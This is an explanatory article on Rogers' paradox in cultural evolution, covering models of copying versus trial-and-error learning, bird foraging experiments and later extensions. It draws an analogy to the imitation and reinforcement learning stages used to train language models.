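# Rogers' paradox and the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning in AI

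## Copying others and learning by trial and error

Rogers' paradox is a result in the theory of cultural evolution, which studies how habits, skills and beliefs pass between individuals and change along the way. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers compared learners that use trial and error with learners that copy others. He found that copying that takes little effort can spread through a population and leave its members, on average, no better off than they were before anybody copied.

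The result is relevant to AI because developers now train language models with the same two kinds of learning. A model first learns to predict what people have written. Later it attempts problems itself, and its developers adjust it according to which attempts succeeded. For models, as for animals and people, one can ask how much of their behavior should come from others and how much from their own trials.

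### Eating what an elder eats

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, explained the two kinds of learning with the problem of choosing foods. In individual learning, which Rogers defined as learning directly from the environment, an animal tries whatever food it comes across. It should avoid the food in future if it falls ill, and can add it to its diet if not. Rats are very good at this, and Rogers attributed their spread over much of the world to their willingness to try unfamiliar foods, though this sometimes leads them to eat poison. In social learning, or learning from others, a rat eats what an elder eats. It is less likely to be poisoned, but it cannot discover that something new in its surroundings is edible, so its diet is narrower.

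In Rogers' model, a copier adopts the behaviour of some member of the previous generation without checking it. Most everyday copying is more careful. A textbook chapter called *Rogers’ Paradox*, which rebuilds the model as a computer simulation, gives the example of a person who eats what the neighbour eats, unless the neighbour looks sickly all the time. Checking the neighbour's health is a small test of the copied behaviour, and much of the later theory concerns copiers who make such tests. From here on, "social learning" and "copying" mean copying without a test unless the text states otherwise.

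Every copied behaviour began with someone who learned it by trial and error, perhaps several generations ago. Copying spares the learner those trials, but if the environment has changed since then, the behaviour may no longer be the right one. The value of copying therefore varies between skills, depending on how hard each is to learn alone and how quickly it becomes outdated. Rogers suggested that the foods available to a band of foragers may change so quickly that tradition is a poor guide to the best diet, whereas hunting techniques are probably much easier to copy than to invent and do not soon become obsolete. To support the point about diet, he cited fieldwork among the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, whose choice of prey and plants fitted a simple evolutionary model that left out copying. He also advised some scepticism about such applications because his own model was so simple.

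### Fitness, and what a flock of finches does

Biologists measure a strategy's success by its fitness, roughly the number of offspring an individual using it can expect. The simulation in *Rogers' Paradox* starts everyone with a fitness of 1, then adds 0.5 if an individual's behaviour suits the environment and subtracts 0.5 if it does not. In the chapter's first run, trial and error always finds the right behaviour but lowers fitness by 0.45, while copying has no such penalty. An individual learner therefore ends up with 1 + 0.5 − 0.45 = 1.05. A copier ends up with 1.5 if the copied behaviour is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, so copying gives higher expected fitness whenever the copied behaviour is right more than 55% of the time. Individuals then reproduce in proportion to their fitness, so the fitter strategy makes up a larger share of the next generation. The population's mean fitness is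 the average across all individuals, including the penalty for trial and error.

A copier's chance of being right depends on who is available to copy, and therefore on how many others are also copying. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that the payoff of a strategy changes with the number of individuals that use it.

In a foraging flock, for example, some birds (producers) search for food, while others (scroungers) watch the producers and eat from what they find. When scroungers are few, each has many finds to choose from and gets more food than a producer. As scroungers multiply, more of them share fewer finds, until they get less food than producers. At some mix in between, both roles get the same amount. This mix is an equilibrium because no bird would gain by changing roles. It is stable because if scroungers become too common, they get less food than producers and some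 go back to searching, and if they become too rare, some producers start scrounging.

Mottley and Giraldeau (2000), in *Experimental evidence that group foragers can converge on predicted producer–scrounger equilibria*, tested this with three captive flocks of spice finches. At any moment, their apparatus let a bird either search for food (produce) or look for another bird's find to exploit (scrounge), but not both. Scroungers' payoff, measured in seeds eaten per second, fell linearly as scroungers became more common, while producers' payoff fell only slightly or not at all. When the birds were free to alternate between the roles, each flock settled at the predicted mix within five to eight days.

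At equilibrium, scroungers eat at the same rate as producers, and that rate is almost the same as it would be without scroungers. Scrounging spreads because it benefits the individual birds that take it up, but the flock as a whole eats hardly any faster. Rogers found a similar result for copying, which spreads because it benefits the individuals who copy but doesn't raise the population's average fitness at equilibrium.

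Unlike the seeds a scrounger eats, though, a copied behaviour is not used up. In Rogers' model the right food is equally good however many individuals eat it. Copying loses value there because the more copiers there are, the fewer individuals check the environment and the older the information in circulation becomes.

The finches also reached their equilibrium without evolution, by switching roles from day to day. Wild birds can form a mixed population by keeping to separate roles. Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017), in *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, followed five subpopulations of great tits feeding at a task that the birds learned from one another. Within four weeks the birds in all five had divided into producers and scroungers, and individuals kept to their roles over three years. Late arrivers and slow learners were more likely to scrounge, and the larger, denser subpopulations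 had proportionally more scroungers. So a flock that is 40% scroungers, to take an invented figure, might consist of specialists or of birds that each scrounge 40% of the time. Rogers' argument covers both cases, since he allowed that animals may inherit only a propensity to learn from others. This matters for the comparison with AI, where a single model usually learns both by copying and by trial and error.

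### How developers make a current AI model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write an answer, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The token probabilities together determine π(y | x), the probability that the model gives the complete answer y to prompt x. In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation.

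Companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, so an open model is the better guide. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented each stage of training for a family of six models. The largest has about 375 billion weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the team trained it to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. In the terms used above, it is copying, because the model is trained only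 to match what the writer wrote, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the writer was right.

Pretraining uses most of the computing power and produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model, which has broad knowledge and no particular application. The K2 Team continued this training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material, including records of AI agents carrying out tasks. A model's behaviour at this point, before any reinforcement learning, is called its pretrained prior. The word comes from statistics, where a prior is what one believes before seeing new evidence.

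The prior is now only partly a summary of human writing. The data pipelines for K2-Horizon produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic (computer-generated) text for pretraining, and four of the six models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens in total. The closed models also use mixed data. OpenAI describes the data for GPT-5.5 as a combination of public internet material, information from partner organisations, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. According to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its corpus holds more than 10 trillion text tokens, some of them synthetic.

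The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses, and train the model to predict the responses. The error measure is the same as before, and only the data differ. People or another model can write the demonstrations. When a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", the method is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples, but that distillation needs an existing teacher and so cannot directly push the best models further. A flock made up entirely of scroungers would be similarly limited, because no bird would be finding food for the others to take.

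Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this compactly. The model receives a prompt x and samples an answer y from its own policy. The answer is then given a score, the reward r(x, y), which in the simplest case is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which with scores of 0 and 1 is the model's success rate.

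Suppose the prompt is an arithmetic problem and the model produces eight answers, two of them correct, for a success rate of 0.25. In the version that Song and colleagues use, each correct answer gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and each wrong answer gets zero. Training then makes the correct answers more probable, using the same likelihood rule as for human text. If all eight answers are wrong, the prompt doesn't change the model. If the model's success rate on a prompt is p, the chance that at least one of N answers is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a problem that the model solves one time in a hundred, sixteen attempts will include a correct answer only about 15% of the time. This kind of trial and error reinforces answers that the model can already produce occasionally, and at first those answers come from the prior.

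Seen this way, reinforcement learning is a model imitating its own successes. The equivalence is exact for scores of 0 and 1 and extends to some other forms of reward, though widely used methods such as PPO and GRPO add other components, including limits on how far one update may move the policy. Imitation and reinforcement learning can use the same updating rule, but they differ in where the answers come from and whether anything has tested them.

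The test can take several forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which outputs people prefer, so human judgement re-enters through the scoring. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or by running code. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five separate copies by reinforcement learning, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining when appropriate. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the copies into one model by combining their weights.

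The team then returned to imitation, using a final round of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations to address gaps in the merged model, such as trouble with unfamiliar formats for agent tasks. Developers therefore treat the usual textbook order, demonstrations before reinforcement learning, as a convention they can depart from when it suits them. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days of this model's post-training, and the final fine-tuning took 8.6 days.

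The stages can overlap. Song and colleagues give each source of training data a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and let the weights change during training. Ordinary staged training is the special case in which one source has all the weight at any given time. In this scheme, the balance between copying and trial and error is a schedule of weights. Developers look for good schedules by experiment, whereas Rogers' model is simple enough that one can calculate the mix by hand.

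## Rogers' model of why cheap copying leaves mean fitness unchanged

Rogers wrote his model to settle a dispute about human culture. In the 1970s and 1980s, sociobiologists explained social behaviour by natural selection, while their critics thought biology constrained culture too weakly to explain much of it. Many sociobiologists relied on what Rogers, borrowing a phrase from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, called the argument from natural origins. They reasoned that natural selection produced the abilities people use to learn culture, and would have altered or destroyed those abilities if the behaviours people learned tended to reduce fitness. They concluded that culture must enhance fitness on the whole, and that a social scientist could therefore predict behaviour by working out what would be fittest, without studying who learned what from whom.

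The argument applies to any species that evolves by natural selection, so a single counterexample is enough to refute it. Rogers proposed an imaginary species, the snerdwump, whose only culture is that some individuals copy others. He asked whether natural selection would spread copying among snerdwumps, and whether a population with copiers would then have a higher mean fitness than one without. He called culture adaptive only if it raised mean fitness.

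### The payoffs of trial and error and of copying

Snerdwumps live in an environment that is in either state 0 or state 1, and each animal adopts either behaviour 0 or behaviour 1. Behaviour that matches the state adds b to a baseline fitness w, and behaviour that doesn't match subtracts b.

| | Environment in state 0 | Environment in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour 0 | w + b | w − b |
| Behaviour 1 | w − b | w + b |

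An animal that guesses is right half the time, so its expected fitness is w. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability u and leaves the environment equally likely to be in either state. Half of all disturbances therefore change nothing, and the state switches once every 2/u generations on average, or once every 20 generations when u = 0.1.

A snerdwump that learns by trial and error always finds the right behaviour, but pays for it in time, energy or exposure to predators. Rogers wrote this price as bc, so that c is the fraction of the benefit that learning uses up. Its fitness is

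w + b(1 − c)

and does not depend on what any other animal does.

Copiers choose whom to copy at random, and a copier's payoff depends on how many generations ago an animal learned the copied behaviour by trial and error. Let p be the share of copiers in the population. The chance that the behaviour is one generation old is 1 − p, because the copied animal must be a trial-and-error learner. The chance that it is two generations old is p(1 − p), because the copied animal must be a copier that itself copied a trial-and-error learner. In general, the chance that it is τ generations old is p^(τ−1)(1 − p).

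Old information is still good if no disturbance has occurred since somebody checked the environment, which has probability (1 − u)^τ. In that case the copier gets the full benefit b. If there has been a disturbance, the copied behaviour is no better than a guess and its expected benefit is zero. The copier's expected benefit is therefore the sum, over all ages τ from 1 upwards, of

b × p^(τ−1)(1 − p) × (1 − u)^τ

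Suppose b = 1, u = 0.1 and half the population copies. Information one generation old contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the sum, information two generations old contributes 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.20, the next term is 0.09, and so on. Each term is p(1 − u) times the one before, here 0.45 times, so this is a geometric series, and its total is the first term divided by one minus that ratio: 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. Copying may also have a cost of its own, which Rogers represented by a fraction s taken off the benefit. The fitness of a copier is then

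w + b(1 − s)(1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u))

This falls steadily as p rises. When copiers are very rare it is w + b(1 − s)(1 − u), because nearly everyone they could copy has just checked the environment. When everybody copies it is w, the same as guessing. Copying can therefore get started if (1 − s)(1 − u) is greater than 1 − c, in other words if a lone copier keeps more of the benefit than a trial-and-error learner does. It spreads until the two payoffs are equal, at a share of copiers of

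1 − (1 − c)u/((1 − u)(c − s))

The sum treats p as constant over many generations. Rogers justified this by assuming that genes for learning change much more slowly than the behaviours in the population. Later authors dropped this assumption, with consequences discussed below.

### A worked example

Set w = b = 1, c = 0.5, s = 0 and u = 0.1. The right behaviour now gives a fitness of 2 and the wrong one 0, before learning costs. Trial and error uses up half the benefit and copying is free. A trial-and-error learner has a fitness of 1.5, while a lone copier in a population of trial-and-error learners has 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Copiers leave more offspring and become more common, with these results:

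| Share of copiers | Fitness of a copier | Fitness of a trial-and-error learner | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 1.86 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.50 | 1.66 |
| 61% | 1.78 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| 89% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 95% | 1.31 | 1.50 | 1.32 |

Copiers stop spreading when they make up 1 − 0.05/0.45, or 89%, of the population. By then a copied behaviour is on average nine generations old, and copiers are right only three times out of four. Their fitness is 1.5, the same as everybody's before copying appeared. Across the whole population, 78% of animals have the right behaviour, against 100% when nobody copied. The fitness lost through these mistakes equals the fitness saved by learning less.

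Rogers measured how well behaviour fits the environment by the correlation between the two, which at the equilibrium mix is

r = (1 − c)/((1 − u)(1 − s))

In the example r is 0.56, whereas a theory that ignored copying would predict a perfect fit, r = 1. If trial and error is almost as efficient as copying, r is close to 1 and such a theory predicts well. If copying is far more efficient, r is close to 0 and the theory explains almost nothing. The formula is therefore evidence against both camps, since the mere fact that a species has culture implies neither strong nor weak biological constraints. Under the formula, heavy copying is also hard to combine with well-fitted behaviour. For copiers to make up 90% of the population with r at 0.9, the environment would have to switch only once in 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

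### The best mix and the equilibrium mix

In the table, mean fitness peaks at about 1.67, when 61% of the population copies, and then declines as copiers spread further. Rogers noted that selection does not maximise mean fitness in his model, but he did not work out where the maximum lies. It follows from his formulas. With free copying (s = 0), the mean fitness of the population is

w + b[(1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − u)) − c(1 − p)]

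The first term in the brackets is the benefit from right behaviour, averaged over everyone, and the second is the cost of trial and error, which only a share 1 − p of the animals pays. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the best share of trial-and-error learners:

(√(u/c) − u)/(1 − u)

The equilibrium share of trial-and-error learners is the same expression without the square root, (u/c − u)/(1 − u). In the example, u/c is 0.2 and its square root is 0.447, so the best share is 39% and the equilibrium share is 11%. Free copying can spread only when u is smaller than c. Then u/c is between zero and one, so it is smaller than its square root, and the equilibrium always has too few trial-and-error learners.

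Selection pushes copying past the best mix because it acts on each animal's own fitness, not on how that animal's way of learning affects the others. At the best mix, with 61% copiers, a copier has a fitness of 1.78 and a trial-and-error learner 1.5, so a learner that switched to copying would gain 0.28. It would also stop supplying fresh information to the animals that copy it, directly or through others. Each of the other copiers would lose a tiny amount, and those losses would also total 0.28. Beyond 61%, the total loss is greater than the gain, but switching still benefits the individual until copiers reach 89%.

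Economists see the same pattern in overused commons. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps all of its milk, while everyone shares the loss of grass. For snerdwumps the shared resource is recent knowledge of the environment, and each additional copier leaves one animal fewer to renew it. Holding the population near 61% would require something the model lacks, such as a reward for animals that learn for themselves.

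### How far the result holds

The result doesn't depend on the model's exact formulas. It requires only that trial-and-error learners have the same fitness however many others copy, and that copiers are fitter than them when rare and less fit when common. At some share of copiers, the two groups are then equally fit, so mean fitness is the same as if no one copied. Easier copying or a steadier environment increases that share, but mean fitness there stays the same.

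Boyd and Richerson found in *Why does culture increase human adaptability?* (1995) that Rogers' result holds whenever the only benefit of copying is that copiers avoid the fitness lost in learning for themselves. Culture raises mean fitness only if it makes individual learning more accurate or reduces the fitness lost in doing it, as Deffner and McElreath summarise in *When Does Selection Favor Learning from the Old?* (2020). It can do so if animals copy only when their own trials fail, for instance, or if they begin their trials from something they have copied.

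#### Copying from older animals

Rogers' snerdwumps all learn, reproduce and die together. Deffner and McElreath gave the model overlapping generations, in which only juveniles learn and adults may live for many more seasons, during which the young can copy them. The paradox remained, because the population's mean fitness was the same with copiers as with trial-and-error learners alone.

Copying did change how well behaviour fitted the environment. If the right behaviour helps an animal survive, animals with the wrong one die sooner, so a higher proportion of older animals have the right one. When trial and error succeeded only half the time, copiers made up 98% of the population if the right behaviour improved survival, and 38% if it improved only fertility. In the first case, almost every animal eventually had the right behaviour, far more than trial and error alone could achieve. But recovery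 after an environmental change was slow because so few animals still learned by trial and error. Mean fitness did not change because some trial-and-error learners remained, and copiers still had to have the same fitness as them.

In a population of roughly constant size, older animals are right more often than younger ones, and so better to copy, only if the share of juveniles that acquire the right behaviour is below 1 − u/(1 − σ). Here u is the chance that the environment changes in a time step, and σ is the yearly survival rate of animals with the wrong behaviour divided by that of animals with the right one. If those survival rates are 0.85 and 0.93, the threshold is about 88% when u is 1% and about 42% when u is 5%.

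#### Copying from neighbours

In Rogers' model anyone can copy anyone. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, placed 6,400 simulated animals on an 80-by-80 grid whose opposite edges joined, so that each animal had eight neighbours. Trial and error always worked but carried a penalty, which they varied from 0.01 to 0.7, while copying carried none. When animals could copy anyone and their offspring could settle anywhere, the results were close to Rogers'. When copying and settling both took place among neighbours, copiers could take over almost the whole grid, and mean fitness then fell below what it would have been without copying.

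A copier next to a trial-and-error learner gets up-to-date information with no loss of fitness, so it does better than that neighbour. Deep inside a region of copiers, everyone repeats outdated behaviour and does badly. But offspring replace only their parents' neighbours, so the two types compete only along the border between their regions, where copiers win. Copiers therefore keep spreading even though the average copier is worse off than the average trial-and-error learner. A mutation may produce a new trial-and-error learner among the copiers, but its neighbours immediately copy it, do better than it and replace it.

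The damage comes from offspring settling near their parents. When animals copied their neighbours but offspring settled anywhere, Rendell and colleagues got the same results as with a fully mixed population. When offspring settled near their parents but animals could copy anyone, copiers took over in a narrower range of conditions. In another version, where an animal's survival depended on its fitness, the spread of copying made the population smaller, or drove it extinct when selection on survival was strong.

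Neighbourhood copying instead raised mean fitness above the no-copying level when the environment had only ten possible states rather than a thousand and the fitness penalty for trial and error was about 0.5 or more. Fitness in this model falls gradually as behaviour gets further from what suits the environment, so with few states an outdated behaviour may still be close to the best one. The young also began life with their parents' behaviour, and since fitter parents had more young, good behaviour became more common among the animals available to copy. When Rendell and colleagues gave newborns a random behaviour instead, the gain disappeared. They suggest that real populations lie somewhere between the grid and full mixing, and mention stone-adze makers in New Guinea who teach their craft only to close relatives.

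#### When learning strategies change as fast as behaviour

The equilibrium mix is a long-run average. In *Model 18*, a tutorial that rebuilds the model with 10,000 simulated agents, the share of copiers fluctuates around 80% when the environment has a 10% chance of changing each generation. Right after a change, every copier is wrong and trial-and-error learners gain ground. Once some of them have found the new right behaviour, copiers can adopt it without trial and error and regain the advantage. Mean fitness moves above and below the trial-and-error level in the process. If the environment never changes, copiers take over almost completely and mean fitness ends up clearly higher, so the paradox depends on environmental change.

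Franz and Nunn (2009), in *Rapid evolution of social learning*, examined what happens when such swings are large, and dropped the assumption that learning strategies evolve much more slowly than behaviour. They simulated 200,000 generations for each combination of settings and averaged fitness over the second half. Populations with copiers often did better than populations of trial-and-error learners alone. With a baseline fitness of 1, the largest gains were roughly 0.3% when the right behaviour was worth 0.1, 15% when it was worth 1 and 120% when it was worth 10. Trial and error became common just after the environment changed, when the population needed it, and rare otherwise. Gains were largest in stable environments and at intermediate learning costs.

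Franz and Nunn concluded that, contrary to Rogers, avoiding the fitness lost to learning can make a population more successful. They thought most animals, including early humans, plausibly lived in environments as stable as their simulations required. However, the largest gains require a single behaviour that makes an animal eleven times as fertile, and for a behaviour that adds a tenth to fitness, Rogers' result holds almost exactly.

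The choice of average also matters. In their equations, the share of trial-and-error learners changes each generation by a factor equal to their fixed fitness divided by the population's mean fitness. If that share neither dies out nor takes over, these factors must cancel over the long run, so the geometric mean of the population's fitness (the nth root of the product of its values over n generations) must equal the fitness of trial and error. Only mutation can upset this balance, by resupplying trial-and-error learners that have nearly vanished. Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean. A population that doubles and then halves returns to its original size, although its ordinary average fitness over the two generations is 1.25. Franz and Nunn seem to have used the ordinary average. If so, much of the gain they report would not make a population grow faster in the long run.

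#### Which models show the paradox

Aoki and Feldman (2014), in *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments*, use the geometric mean and find that the paradox still holds in a similar model where strategies and behaviour change together. They review eleven models and state whether the paradox holds in eight of them.

| What the model assumes | Does the paradox occur? |
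|---|---|
| Learning strategies change far more slowly than behaviour (Rogers) | Always |
| Strategies and behaviour change together, and each environmental change brings a new state | Always |
| The same, but the environment alternates between two states | Not in all cases |
| Right behaviour goes out of date at a steady rate | Not in all cases |
| Sites with different environments, linked by migration | Not in all cases |
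| Some learners copy first and try for themselves if that fails | Not in all cases |
| Each animal uses trial and error with a fixed, inherited probability | No |
| Animals learn in two stages of life and may learn differently in each | No |

Aoki and Feldman point out that the paradox follows from Rogers' method, because he finds the equilibrium mix by setting the two payoffs equal. The payoffs have to be equal only while both types of learner exist. In the first three models marked "not in all cases", copiers can under some conditions replace all the trial-and-error learners and still do well, so their payoff no longer has to equal the fixed payoff of trial-and-error learning.

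In this model, suppose the environment alternates between two states, trial and error carries a 0.4 risk of death, and the wrong behaviour reduces survival by 0.5. A population of trial-and-error learners then has a fitness of 0.6. A population of copiers has a long-run fitness of √0.5, or about 0.71, because copying keeps both behaviours in circulation and the one that is wrong today will be right after the next switch. If behaviour instead goes out of date steadily, at 10% per generation, a population of copiers reaches a fitness of 0.9. Individuals with the wrong behaviour die more often, so the survivors whom the next generation copies have the right behaviour more often than the population they came from. Aoki and Feldman remark that this replaces one paradox with another, since the population with the highest mean fitness is now one in which nobody discovers anything new.

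In the model with migration, each site's environment never changes, and copied behaviour fails only when the individual using it moves to another site. Copiers alone can then sustain a larger total population than trial-and-error learners. In the grid model of Rendell and colleagues, by contrast, an environmental change could leave a whole region of copiers with nothing useful to copy.

Rogers meant his argument to cover animals that each mix both kinds of learning, but this case is harder to interpret. In the version that Aoki and Feldman analyse, the stable probability of trial and error gives a higher long-run fitness than trial and error alone, though less than the best possible. They say it is unclear why this differs from the model with separate types, but their stability condition may explain it. The condition sets the harmonic mean of the population's fitness, which gives extra weight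 to bad generations, equal to the fitness of trial and error alone. Long-run fitness is the geometric mean, which is higher than the harmonic mean whenever fitness varies. If this is the explanation, the gain comes from variation in fitness between generations and would be small where that variation is small.

### Why it counts as a paradox

Rendell and colleagues call the result "not inherently paradoxical". Population geneticists had known for decades that selection can fail to raise mean fitness when a type's success depends on how common it is. Rogers himself described that part of his finding as hardly new.

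Rogers' result looks paradoxical only when compared with human history. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) note in *The cultural niche* that over the last 60,000 years humans have spread across the globe and now occupy a wider range than any other land animal. Many researchers credit this to people learning from one another, which is commonly thought to help because it saves everyone the trouble of finding things out alone. In Rogers' model copying provides that saving, but the population is no better off. So if human culture is adaptive, as Rogers thought most people would agree, the saving alone is not enough to explain why.

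Rogers listed four things his model leaves out that might allow copying to raise mean fitness. Snerdwumps, the model's imaginary creatures, do not prefer to copy successful individuals. They have no bias towards behaviours that raise fitness. They never improve a copied behaviour by trial and error, so its value can only decay as it passes between generations. And their choice between copying and trial and error does not depend on how good the available information is. Rogers could not say how much each of these mattered.

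## Learners that switch between copying and trial and error

A snerdwump either copies or learns by trial and error all its life, even when the other method would serve it better. *Model 18* points out that real organisms use both. An animal that can do both needs a rule for choosing between them, and under several such rules copying raises the mean fitness of the population.

### Two orders of learning

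Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed the critical social learner, or copy-first learner, which copies somebody and then checks whether the copied behaviour is any good. It keeps the behaviour if so, and otherwise turns to trial and error, which carries a fitness penalty, and keeps whatever it finds. The conditional social learner, or try-first learner, tries for itself first and copies somebody only if the trial fails.

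Enquist and colleagues also relaxed two of Rogers' assumptions by letting trial and error sometimes fail and copying sometimes be inaccurate. If trials always worked, the try-first learner would never copy and would behave like an ordinary trial-and-error learner.

With the default settings of *Model 18*, for example, a trial finds the right behaviour half the time and lowers fitness by 0.2 whether or not it succeeds. The right behaviour adds 1 to a baseline fitness of 1, and a wrong one adds nothing. In 10% of generations the environment changes and all the old behaviour becomes wrong. (The tutorial's text calls its parameter v, set at 0.9, the chance of a change, but its code treats v as the chance of no change.) Copying does not lower fitness, and the learner can always tell whether a copied behaviour is right.

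Trial and error alone gives a fitness of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.30. In a population of only trial-and-error learners and copiers that don't test what they copy, 83% are copiers at Rogers' equilibrium. A third of the population then has the right behaviour, and mean fitness is again 1.30.

Now suppose everyone is a copy-first learner, and let q be the share of the population with the right behaviour, averaged over many generations. A copy is good if the individual copied was right and the environment has not changed since, which has probability 0.9q. The remaining learners try for themselves, and half of them succeed. So

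q = 0.9q + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9q)

which gives q = 0.5/0.55, or 91%. About 82% of copies are good, so only 18% of learners ever pay for a trial, and the average cost of learning is 0.18 × 0.2, or 0.036. Mean fitness is 1 + 0.909 − 0.036 = 1.87.

If everyone is a try-first learner, half succeed at once and the other half copy:

q = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9q

This is the same equation rearranged, so 91% of learners are right here too. Under either rule, a learner ends up wrong only if both its copy and its trial fail, whichever comes first. But the order does affect fitness. Every learner that tries first loses 0.2 in fitness, so mean fitness is 1 + 0.909 − 0.2 = 1.71.

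The averages hide a cycle that starts again with each environmental change:

| Generations since the last change | Share with the right behaviour (either rule) | Mean fitness, copy-first | Mean fitness, try-first | Mean fitness, trial and error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.83 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 94% | 1.91 | 1.74 | 1.30 |
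| 4 | 97% | 1.96 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| Long-run average | 91% | 1.87 | 1.71 | 1.30 |

In a generation when the environment changes, every copy fails and everyone falls back on trial and error, so the population does exactly as well as one that never copied. It does better in every other generation. The gain therefore holds however one averages fitness over time, unlike some of the gains that Franz and Nunn reported.

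Copy-first learners do almost the same amount of trial and error as the population at Rogers' equilibrium (18% of them in an average generation, against 17%), but 91% of them have the right behaviour, compared with a third in Rogers' mix. In Rogers' mix, some animals are born trial-and-error learners and run trials even when they could have copied a good behaviour. Copy-first learners run trials only when their copies have just failed, and a good behaviour, once found, stays in circulation until the next change.

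Copy-first learners also drive out the pure trial-and-error learners on whose fixed payoff Rogers' result depends. A lone copy-first learner among trial-and-error learners has a fitness of about 1.6, already above 1.30, and the figure climbs to 1.87 as the rule spreads and the population becomes a better place to copy from. (The formula in the tutorial's appendix puts the final figure slightly lower, at 1.85, because it counts a trial only when the environment has changed and leaves out learners who copied somebody who was wrong to begin with.)

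### Which rule is stable

A rule is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative does better. In the example, copy-first is stable when copying doesn't reduce payoff. A try-first mutant would be right equally often but lose more payoff to trials. A pure copier would do worse because it would skip the trials, each of which reduces payoff by 0.2 but adds 0.5 on average.

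If copying has a cost s of its own, the comparison changes. A copy-first learner always pays s and pays for a trial only when the copy fails. A try-first learner always pays for a trial and pays s only when the trial fails. Copy-first comes out ahead when

s / (chance that a copy is good) < (cost of a trial) / (chance that a trial succeeds)

Each side is a cost per success, so the learner should begin with the method whose cost is lower. In the example, trials cost 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 per success. A copy is good 82% of the time, so copying first costs less until the cost of a copy, s, reaches 0.82 × 0.4, or about 0.33. Above that, try-first is stable until s reaches about 0.82, where a copy costs as much as it is worth on average and plain trial and error takes over.

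Try-first therefore does better here only if copying costs more than one and a half times as much as trial and error. This would be unusual for most skills, but it could happen where the only people worth copying live far away or charge for lessons.

Enquist and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about copy-first. They found that it is always superior to pure copying and usually fitter than trial and error alone. It is also evolutionarily stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is very variable, or copying has a much higher cost than trial and error. Each of these conditions raises the cost per successful copy, either by making successful copies rarer or by raising the cost of every copy. They also found that stability depends little on how often trials succeed. The same is true in the example: as long as a copy costs less than 0.18, copy-first is stable for any trial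 success rate from just over 20%, below which trials are not worth their cost, up to 100%. When trials succeed less often, fewer people are right and copying works less well, but starting with a trial gets worse faster.

### Environments that differ from place to place

In these calculations, everyone shares the same environment at any one time. Rendell and colleagues tested the two rules on their grid of simulated animals, letting all four types compete: trial-and-error learners, pure copiers, copy-first learners and try-first learners. Trials succeeded half the time, and copying reduced fitness by 0.02. When the whole grid shared one environment, the results were almost the same as those of Enquist and colleagues, and pure copiers never became more common than mutation alone made them.

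In the next version of the model, conditions varied across the grid, so that two neighbouring cells had the same environment only about 44% of the time. Copying a neighbour now often gave an animal a behaviour that suited the neighbour's cell and not its own. Try-first beat copy-first over a much wider range of settings than before. Copy-first dominated only when the penalty for a trial was high, typically at least about ten times the penalty for a copy.

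Rendell and colleagues explain this by the failure rate of copies. When copies often fail, the copy-first learner often pays for both kinds of learning. That is true, but by itself it would not give a ratio of ten. Their condition for copy-first to do better is

(cost of a trial) × S − (cost of a copy) × T > α × (1 − S) × (1 − T)

where S is the chance that a copy is right and T the chance that a trial succeeds. With zero on the right-hand side, this is the cost-per-success rule again. The term α is how much better a failed copy is, on average, than a behaviour picked at random. In the standard setting, a behaviour one step away from the best one earns half the full payoff. An animal that has survived and bred nearby is likely to be at least roughly right, so even a bad copy tends to be a near miss.

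The order of learning then matters even when both methods fail, because learners in the model must keep whatever they tried last. A copy-first learner discards the near miss it copied, tries for itself, fails, and is left with a random behaviour. A try-first learner fails on its own, then copies and ends with the near miss. Suppose copies are right 40% of the time, trials are right 50% of the time, and each copy lowers the learner's payoff by 0.02. If near misses are worth no more than random behaviour, copying first is better when each trial lowers the payoff by more than 0.025. If near misses are worth 0.2 more, that threshold rises to 0.175, nearly nine times the reduction from a copy. Near misses therefore account for most of the reversal in this case.

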